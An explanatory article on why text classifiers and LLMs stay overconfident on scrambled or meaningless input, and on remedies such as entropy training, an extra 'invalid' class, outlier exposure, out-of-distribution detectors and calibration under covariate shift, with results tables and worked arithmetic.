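A model that can reconstruct the original sentence has better grounds for confidence than one that ignores word order. The best-known evidence that LLMs can do this comes from *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023), which scrambled all the letters within each word of recent news sentences, left the words in order, and asked LLMs to restore the text. GPT-4 removed about 96% of the character errors when the prompt included three solved examples, and GPT-3.5 removed 73%.

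GPT-4 could also use the scrambled text. On mathematics questions with five options, its accuracy fell only from 66.9% to 64.2% when the researchers scrambled every word of the question but left the numbers intact. GPT-3.5 fell from 52.8% to 29.9%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. In one case, GPT-4 wrote out the unscrambled question before solving it.

Scrambled letters are in one way easier to restore than shuffled words. The letters of "ermtnoTuna" can form few English words other than "tournament", but "Sam", "beats" and "John" can form both "Sam beats John" and "John beats Sam". *Word Form Matters* found that LLMs recover a scrambled word mainly from its letters and less from the words around it. Relying on letters would not help when the words are intact and only their order is lost.

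LLMs struggle to put scrambled text back in order even when there is only one right answer. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) scrambled fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Without solved examples, the twelve LLMs they tested often restored fewer than 35% of the expressions. This is well above guessing, since four characters have only 24 possible orders, but far from reliable. Models may do better on ordinary sentences, because fixed expressions depend more on convention than on grammar.

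A model that restores distorted text before classifying it can still be overconfident if it ignores the chance that it restored the text wrongly. Suppose a model restores the right sentence 70% of the time and then classifies it with 95% accuracy, but is right only half the time when the restoration is wrong. Its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 82%. If it assumes every restoration is correct and reports 95% confidence, it is overconfident by about 13 points.

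No published test appears to measure how confident 2026 models are on sentences with shuffled words. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), the nearest recent experiment, tested how accurately LLMs identify what a user wants from a short request, but did not measure confidence. Swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by an average of 2.2 points among the 28 models that did reasonably well on clean text. Such swaps are much milder than a full shuffle, and the words of a request such as "play some jazz" reveal the intent in any order.

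Older results with full shuffling also leave the question open. *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024) gave LLMs the facts needed to answer a question, with the words of each fact in random order, and accuracy hardly changed. The models might have restored the order internally or matched words between the facts and the question, as RoBERTa did on QNLI.

*How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that LLMs always use word order well. The models had to pick the grammatical sentence from each pair. They were right 71.6% of the time when both sentences contained the same words in a different order, compared with 87.9% for other pairs. People showed no such large difference. The ungrammatical sentences were carefully written to be almost grammatical, so a fully shuffled sentence should be easier to recognise as ungrammatical.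 However, a model that recognised this might still be just as confident when asked whether the sentence was a favourable review.

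## What lowers confidence on bad inputs, and what does it cost?

Training a classifier on examples of meaningless text can make it reject nearly all text of the same kind, and in the main experiment this lowered accuracy by less than two points. Protection against other kinds of bad input is much less reliable, and ordinary calibration provides almost none. The remedies differ in the data they need and the requirements they meet.

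| Remedy | What it needs | What it can achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary calibration | Labelled examples of normal inputs | Calibration on similar inputs |
| Training on bad inputs | Examples of bad inputs | Low confidence on invalid inputs, or their rejection |
| Separate detector | A score for unfamiliarity and a threshold | Ranking familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones |
| Ensemble | Several trained networks | Lower confidence where the networks disagree |
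| Shift-aware calibration | Unlabelled inputs from the new source | Calibration on that source |

### Ordinary calibration

Gupta and colleagues tested whether better calibration would change how RoBERTa responds to meaningless text. They tried temperature scaling, label smoothing and focal loss. Focal loss multiplies the usual loss on each example by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. At p = 0.9, the loss is a hundredth of the usual, so raising p further reduces it very little.

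The table shows their results on the inference dataset MNLI, including how many answers stayed the same after the researchers altered the text.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE, in points | Agreement, word order changed | Agreement, translation program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.31% | 11 | 82.35% | 57.02% |
| Label smoothing | 86.89% | 6 | 81.85% | 56.30% |
| Focal loss | 86.98% | 5 | 80.39% | 56.49% |
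| Temperature scaling | 87.31% | 9 | 81.49% | 57.04% |

All three methods reduced the expected calibration error (ECE), but agreement hardly changed. Temperature scaling never changes an answer, so the reported drop from 82.35% to 81.49% must have another cause, such as a fresh set of random shuffles. The drop with label smoothing is even smaller, so only the two-point change with focal loss might be a real effect.

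Agreement is also an incomplete test, because a classifier can keep its answer while becoming less confident in it. Temperature scaling lowers confidence on meaningless text, but also on genuine text, so a confidence threshold separates the two barely better than before.

Temperature scaling raised the ECE on SST-2's film reviews from 5 points to 24. The classifier was right about 94% of the reviews, so overconfidence could account for at most 6 of those 24 points. The rest must have come from underconfidence on ordinary reviews.

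Feng and colleagues, who reduced questions to one or two words, explain that temperature scaling fails here because it adjusts confidence to fit the held-out examples as a whole, so it can't correct overconfidence on particular inputs. Label smoothing and focal loss have a similar limitation because they change the loss only on ordinary examples, not garbled ones.

Stopping training early doesn't solve the problem either. Overconfidence on ordinary text grows late in training, so Feng and colleagues repeated their word deletions on copies of a network saved after every epoch. The early copies behaved much like the final one.

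### Rewarding uncertainty on bad inputs

A more direct method is to show the network bad inputs during training and reward it for spreading its probability evenly on them. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, so the loss becomes:

loss = cross-entropy on ordinary examples − λ × entropy on bad inputs

Training minimises this loss, so the minus sign rewards high entropy. The number λ sets how much the bad inputs count. Gupta and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 5 and chose 0.1, because large values lowered accuracy on ordinary text.

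Two of the papers that use this method give a formula with a sign that contradicts their stated aim. Gupta and colleagues' formula adds the entropy to a loss that training minimises, which would reward certainty on meaningless text. Sinha and colleagues' formula minimises a sum that training should maximise. As written, it would also reward wrong answers on ordinary examples, yet their classifier stayed accurate. Both signs are probably misprints. Feng and colleagues give the correct signs.

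After this training, average agreement in Gupta and colleagues' experiment fell to 35%, close to the 33% expected by chance on MNLI, and confidence on the altered text also fell considerably.

### Adding a class for invalid text

Softmax has no output for "none of these", but an engineer can add one. Gupta and colleagues added an "invalid" class to RoBERTa and trained the model on all nine of their alterations. They compared this with a plain confidence threshold and with a threshold applied after entropy training.

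In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy on ordinary text and the second is the share of invalid inputs caught. A genuine input that the classifier rejects counts as an error.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Threshold only | Entropy training and threshold | Extra class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 87.31% | 83.40% / 57.95% | 86.11% / 89.22% | 85.44% / 97.10% |
| SNLI | 90.87% | 88.01% / 54.68% | 89.65% / 93.54% | 90.88% / 98.41% |
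| QQP | 90.70% | 90.25% / 29.20% | 90.29% / 88.72% | 90.08% / 95.24% |
| MRPC | 89.46% | 89.46% / 36.82% | 88.24% / 99.43% | 88.73% / 99.78% |
| SST-2 | 94.04% | 90.37% / 35.79% | 92.66% / 95.41% | 92.78% / 96.35% |

The extra class caught the most invalid inputs on every dataset. It lowered accuracy by between 0 points (on SNLI) and 1.9 points (on MNLI). On MNLI, a plain threshold lowered accuracy by twice as much and caught far fewer invalid inputs.

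Whether the extra class is worth losing 1.9 points of accuracy depends on how common garbled text is. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 inputs are garbled. On MNLI's figures, the extra class would catch nearly all 10 but cause about 19 additional errors among the 990 genuine inputs. If every error matters equally, the extra class breaks even when about 1.9% of inputs are garbled, and the plain threshold breaks even at about 6.3%. Below these rates, a system would make fewer errors without the protection, although one confident answer to a meaningless input may do more harm than several ordinary mistakes.

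The method also needs a lot of altered text. The researchers made all nine kinds from each of half the training examples, so for sentence pairs there were up to 4.5 altered examples for every ordinary one. Training RoBERTa with the extra class took 14 hours on MNLI. When the training data contained too many examples with deleted or replaced words, the network sometimes stopped learning and gave every input the same label, so the researchers had to use fewer of those examples.

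A classifier with an extra class might assign 99% to "invalid" when given a bad input. Its largest probability is then still high, so software that reads only that number would miss the warning. Training with an entropy term keeps the original labels and brings the probabilities on such inputs closer to the 1/K standard, which suits a system that already refers low-confidence cases to a person.

### Why one third is the floor

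Sinha and colleagues used entropy training on RoBERTa-large, with one shuffled version of each MNLI example. Before this training, the model gave the correct label to at least one of 100 shuffled versions for 98.4% of the test examples. Afterwards, it did so for 32.8%. The researchers note that the figure never came close to zero and suggest that other methods might lower it further.

But a figure near zero would be a strange goal. A classifier that answers "neutral" to every shuffled pair is right about all the pairs whose original label was "neutral". On a test set with equal numbers of the three labels, it scores one third, however many times each pair is shuffled. A classifier that guesses at random on each shuffle would score close to 100% with enough shuffles. To score below one third on such a test set, a classifier would have to recover information about the correct label and use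 it to avoid that label.

The result was between 32.8% and 33.4% on all seven test sets, so the trained network was almost certainly giving nearly every shuffled pair the same label. This makes the figure a poor measure of uncertainty. A network that always chose "neutral" would score about one third whether it split its probability 34%, 33% and 33% or was 99% confident in that label. The entropy term makes the nearly even split more likely, but the drop from 98.4% to 32.8% doesn't prove it.

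After the training, accuracy on ordinary text from MNLI and SNLI rose by 0.2 to 0.8 points. On the three parts of the adversarial dataset ANLI, it rose by 1.4 points on one and fell by 1.3 and 2.5 on the others. Although the network had seen shuffled sentences only from MNLI, it also showed its new response to shuffled sentences from other datasets.

### Choosing the bad examples

Feng and colleagues trained their networks on the short fragments that their deletion procedure had produced. They then ran the procedure again on the retrained networks, which is a harder test than giving them the old fragments again.

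| Task | Words left, before | Words left, after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD (answering questions about a paragraph) | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.41% | 78.03% |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.71% | 85.72% |
| VQA (answering questions about a photograph) | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.61% | 61.54% |

Accuracy hardly changed, and the fragments became longer and more sensible. The question about Astor's money, which had shrunk to "did", now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", and confidence in the answer was 52% instead of 91%. People also got more of the fragments right. Their score on the SQuAD fragments rose from 31.7% to 51.6%, still far below the 80.6% they reached on the full questions.

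The improvement was smaller on SNLI, where the search still cut hypotheses to about two words on average. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues still found plenty of new fooling images after retraining digit classifiers.

The researchers also trained the networks on sentences cut to the same length as the fragments by deleting words at random, which requires no search. This improved neither accuracy nor the length of the fragments that the search later found. So the useful examples were the ones on which the network had been wrongly confident, and finding them requires searching through the training data.

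### Training on word order

Pham and colleagues gave RoBERTa extra training in spotting sentences with two words swapped, which made it change more of its answers after shuffling. Engineers can make the swapped sentences from the task's own data without any new labels. The training also did no harm to reading comprehension on SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, where the average score went from 80.62 to 80.75.

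This is an additional round of fine-tuning, whereas StructBERT, a 2020 model that Pham and colleagues discuss, builds word order into pretraining by adding the tasks of restoring the order of words and sentences. On the small entailment dataset RTE, adding these tasks raised the accuracy of BERT-large by 13 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 0.9.

Making a classifier more sensitive to word order may not lower its confidence on shuffled text. It could change its label for a shuffled question from "duplicate" to "not duplicate" and remain just as confident. Pham and colleagues would count the negative label as a rejection, but the confidence would be no closer to 1/K. They measured accuracy and agreement after the extra training, but not confidence, so the effect on confidence is unknown.

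### Does the protection extend to new distortions?

The extra class caught 97.10% of invalid inputs on MNLI, but the classifier had been trained on the same kinds of distortion. A working system will also receive kinds of garbled text that its developers didn't think of. To simulate this, Gupta and colleagues trained the extra class on one alteration at a time and tested it on all nine. The table shows the percentage of invalid inputs caught for a selection of these tests.

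| Trained on | Random order | Reverse order | Half replaced with random words | Half deleted | Translation program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 99.6 | 99.9 | 49.5 | 32.9 | 52.3 |
| First text's words in alphabetical order | 67.8 | 77.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Half deleted | 94.4 | 95.2 | 82.9 | 94.8 | 42.0 |
| Translation program | 21.3 | 41.3 | 76.6 | 58.6 | 98.6 |

A classifier trained on random order is almost completely protected against reverse order, but it catches only a third of the texts with half their words deleted. Training on deletion transfers best, averaging 87% on the eight alterations not used in training, while training on the first text's words in alphabetical order transfers worst, averaging 33%. The classifier trained on alphabetical order may have learned to recognise a second text that copies all the words of the first, a pattern the other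 alterations don't share. Similarly, the image network that Nguyen and colleagues retrained had learned the style of their generator.

Deleted words and the translation program's output were the hardest alterations to catch without specific training. Crowd workers were also least likely to call these texts incomprehensible (86% and 80%, respectively). Some of the missed texts may therefore still have made sense, but this can't account for a catch rate of 0.7%.

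These figures don't include how often each classifier rejected genuine text. Training on deletion may look best partly because it produced a classifier that rejects more text of every kind.

Outlier exposure tries to improve transfer with variety. Instead of altering the task's own examples, the engineer collects a large, mixed set of inputs from unrelated sources and trains the network to give all of them even probabilities. The usual form replaces the entropy term with a cross-entropy whose target is 1/K for every class:

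loss = cross-entropy on ordinary examples + λ × cross-entropy between 1/K and the probabilities on outliers

Both versions of the loss are lowest when the probabilities are even, but they differ on inputs about which the network is already very confident. With two classes and a margin of 8, a small reduction in the margin lowers the outlier-exposure term almost 200 times as much as it lowers the entropy term, because the entropy of a nearly certain answer barely changes when it becomes slightly less certain. Outlier exposure therefore acts most strongly on the most confident predictions, where entropy training is weakest.

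The method assumes that the collected outliers have something in common with the bad inputs that will arrive later. Well-formed articles and captions could train a review classifier to detect text that isn't a review. They would do little to train it to detect reviews with shuffled words, because their own words are in normal order. An engineer worried about shuffled text would need to include some in the outlier set.

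### Separate detectors

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and computes a separate score for how unfamiliar an input is. The system rejects inputs whose score is beyond a threshold. The classifier's answers stay the same for every accepted input, so accuracy falls only when the detector rejects genuine inputs.

The energy score uses information that softmax throws away:

energy = −ln[exp(logit 1) + exp(logit 2) + … + exp(logit K)]

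Suppose one input has logits of 10 and 2, and another has 2 and −6. Both have a margin of 8, so the classifier is 99.97% confident in each. Their energies are about −10 and −2, so a threshold between them would accept the first input and reject the second. Using energy this way relies on familiar inputs producing larger logits, which training doesn't guarantee. Wei and colleagues saw the logits grow on unfamiliar house numbers as well as on familiar photographs. In a ReLU network, an input far from the training data can also have very large logits, which would make it look familiar.

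Other detectors look at the network's last layer before the logits, where it represents each input as a list of numbers. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far this list is from the average for each class, relative to how much the training examples vary. If the numbers vary independently, the formula is:

distance² = sum over the numbers of [(value − class average) ÷ standard deviation]²

A difference of 3 counts as a distance of 3 for a number whose standard deviation is 1, but only 0.3 for one whose standard deviation is 10. The full version also accounts for correlations between the numbers. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class average. It works best when each class forms a single, roughly bell-shaped cloud. If a "positive" class contains two separate groups of reviews, its average may fall in the empty space between them, and a strange input that landed there would look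 typical.

A nearest-neighbour detector avoids that assumption by measuring how far an input is from the stored training examples, usually from the tenth or fiftieth closest so that a single odd example has little influence. But it has to store those examples and search them for every new input. A base-size RoBERTa trained on SNLI would need 549,000 lists of 768 numbers, or about 1.7 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

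Both distance methods fail when the network represents a bad input much like a good one. Pearce and colleagues found this overlap with unfamiliar images, and Lehmann and colleagues found that the output of some satellite encoders barely changed when clouds covered the image. A sentiment classifier that relies on the word "thrilling" may represent a review and the same review with its words shuffled so similarly that no distance measure could separate them.

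The pretrained network can evidently tell shuffled sentences from intact ones. In Pham and colleagues' extra training task, RoBERTa detected a swap of just two words with about 95% accuracy. An engineer could use such a network to filter inputs before they reach the classifier. But if its errors were evenly divided between altered and intact sentences, it would also reject about 5% of intact sentences, a larger loss than the extra class caused on any dataset. A filter trained on completely shuffled sentences would have an easier task and might reject fewer intact ones, but these experiments didn't test one.

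Ensembles worked better on corrupted photographs than the other methods Ovadia and colleagues tested. They are less promising for meaningless text, because averaging lowers confidence only where the networks disagree. On most of Feng and colleagues' SNLI fragments, a second network gave the same answer as the first, so an average of the two would probably stay confident on many of them.

### Calibration for a new source

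Inputs from a new source usually still have correct labels, so rejecting them discards correct predictions. The aim is then to correct the classifier's confidence, preferably without labelling the new inputs. Most methods for this assume covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not.

Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.80 to each photograph in a group, two thirds of them taken by day and one third at night. It classifies 90% of the day photographs and 60% of the night ones correctly, or 80% overall, so it is calibrated. If the proportions are reversed, its accuracy falls to 70% while its confidence stays at 0.80.

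Importance weighting corrects this by weighting each old photograph by how common its kind is in the new data relative to the old. Day photographs get a weight of one half and night photographs a weight of 2, which gives the correct accuracy of 70%. The method becomes unreliable when the old data contain few examples of a kind that is common in the new data. If 1% of the old photographs and half of the new ones were taken at night, then among 1,000 old photographs, the ten night photographs would carry half of the total weight, and a temperature fitted to the weighted data would depend heavily on chance. If the old data contained no night photographs, weighting could not account for them.

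Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) argue in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that matching the whole mix of inputs is unnecessary. They prove that under covariate shift, a classifier's accuracy at a given confidence stays the same if and only if its average chance of being right on inputs at that confidence is the same in the old and new data. If the classifier had been right about 80% of both the day and the night photographs, changing the mix would not have changed its accuracy.

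The proof is short and the condition is close to a restatement of what calibration requires. Its practical value is that an engineer can estimate the averages without labels for the new data. Dong and colleagues add a second output layer, trained on the old data, that estimates how likely each answer is to be right. They then sort the inputs into confidence bins and compute:

loss = sum over bins of (share of new inputs in the bin) × |average estimate for old inputs − average estimate for new inputs|

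In the example, the estimates for the photographs at 0.80 confidence would average 80% in the old data and 70% in the new. If that bin held 30% of the new photographs, it would add 3 points to the loss. Training on this loss together with the usual one encourages the network to give day and night photographs different confidence levels. With 0.90 for day photographs and 0.60 for night ones, it would be calibrated for any mix of the two.

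The researchers compared their method with several others on three collections of digits, two handwritten (MNIST and USPS) and one of house numbers. They trained on two collections at a time and tested on the third. The table shows the ECE in points for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | What it assumes | MNIST | USPS | House numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
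| No correction | New images resemble the old ones | 27.3 | 22.9 | 61.9 |
| Temperature scaling | New images resemble the held-out ones | 27.7 | 22.7 | 61.3 |
| TransCal (importance weighting) | The old data include images like the new ones | 26.9 | 21.8 | 63.7 |
| DRL (training for unfavourable shifts) | The old data include images like the new ones | 22.3 | 15.5 | 23.7 |
| PseudoCal (calibrating on blended images) | The blends resemble the new images | 9.1 | 8.9 | 52.4 |
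| Expectation consistency | The added layer judges new images correctly | 8.5 | 8.1 | 21.5 |
| Calibration with labels for the new images | Someone has labelled them | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Temperature scaling and importance weighting barely helped. PseudoCal worked well on handwriting but badly on house numbers, where DRL did much better. The new method was about as good as the better of the two each time. It led the best competitor by 0.6 to 2.2 points, not much more than the variation between runs. Accuracy rose or fell by less than 2 points.

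An error of 21.5 points is still very large. With labels for the new images, the error fell to about one point, so labelling some of the new data would help far more than choosing the best label-free method.

The remaining error may come from the added layer. It learns only from old images and receives the same representation as the classifier, so it can share the classifier's mistakes. Suppose answers given with 0.80 confidence are right only 50% of the time on the new images. If the layer estimates 80%, the estimate matches the confidence, and the loss does not lower it. The method avoids the huge weights of importance weighting, but it still depends on what the network learned from the old data.

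These methods all estimate how often a classifier's answers are right, so an engineer dealing with a spammer's random words would still need a detector or a classifier trained to reject them.
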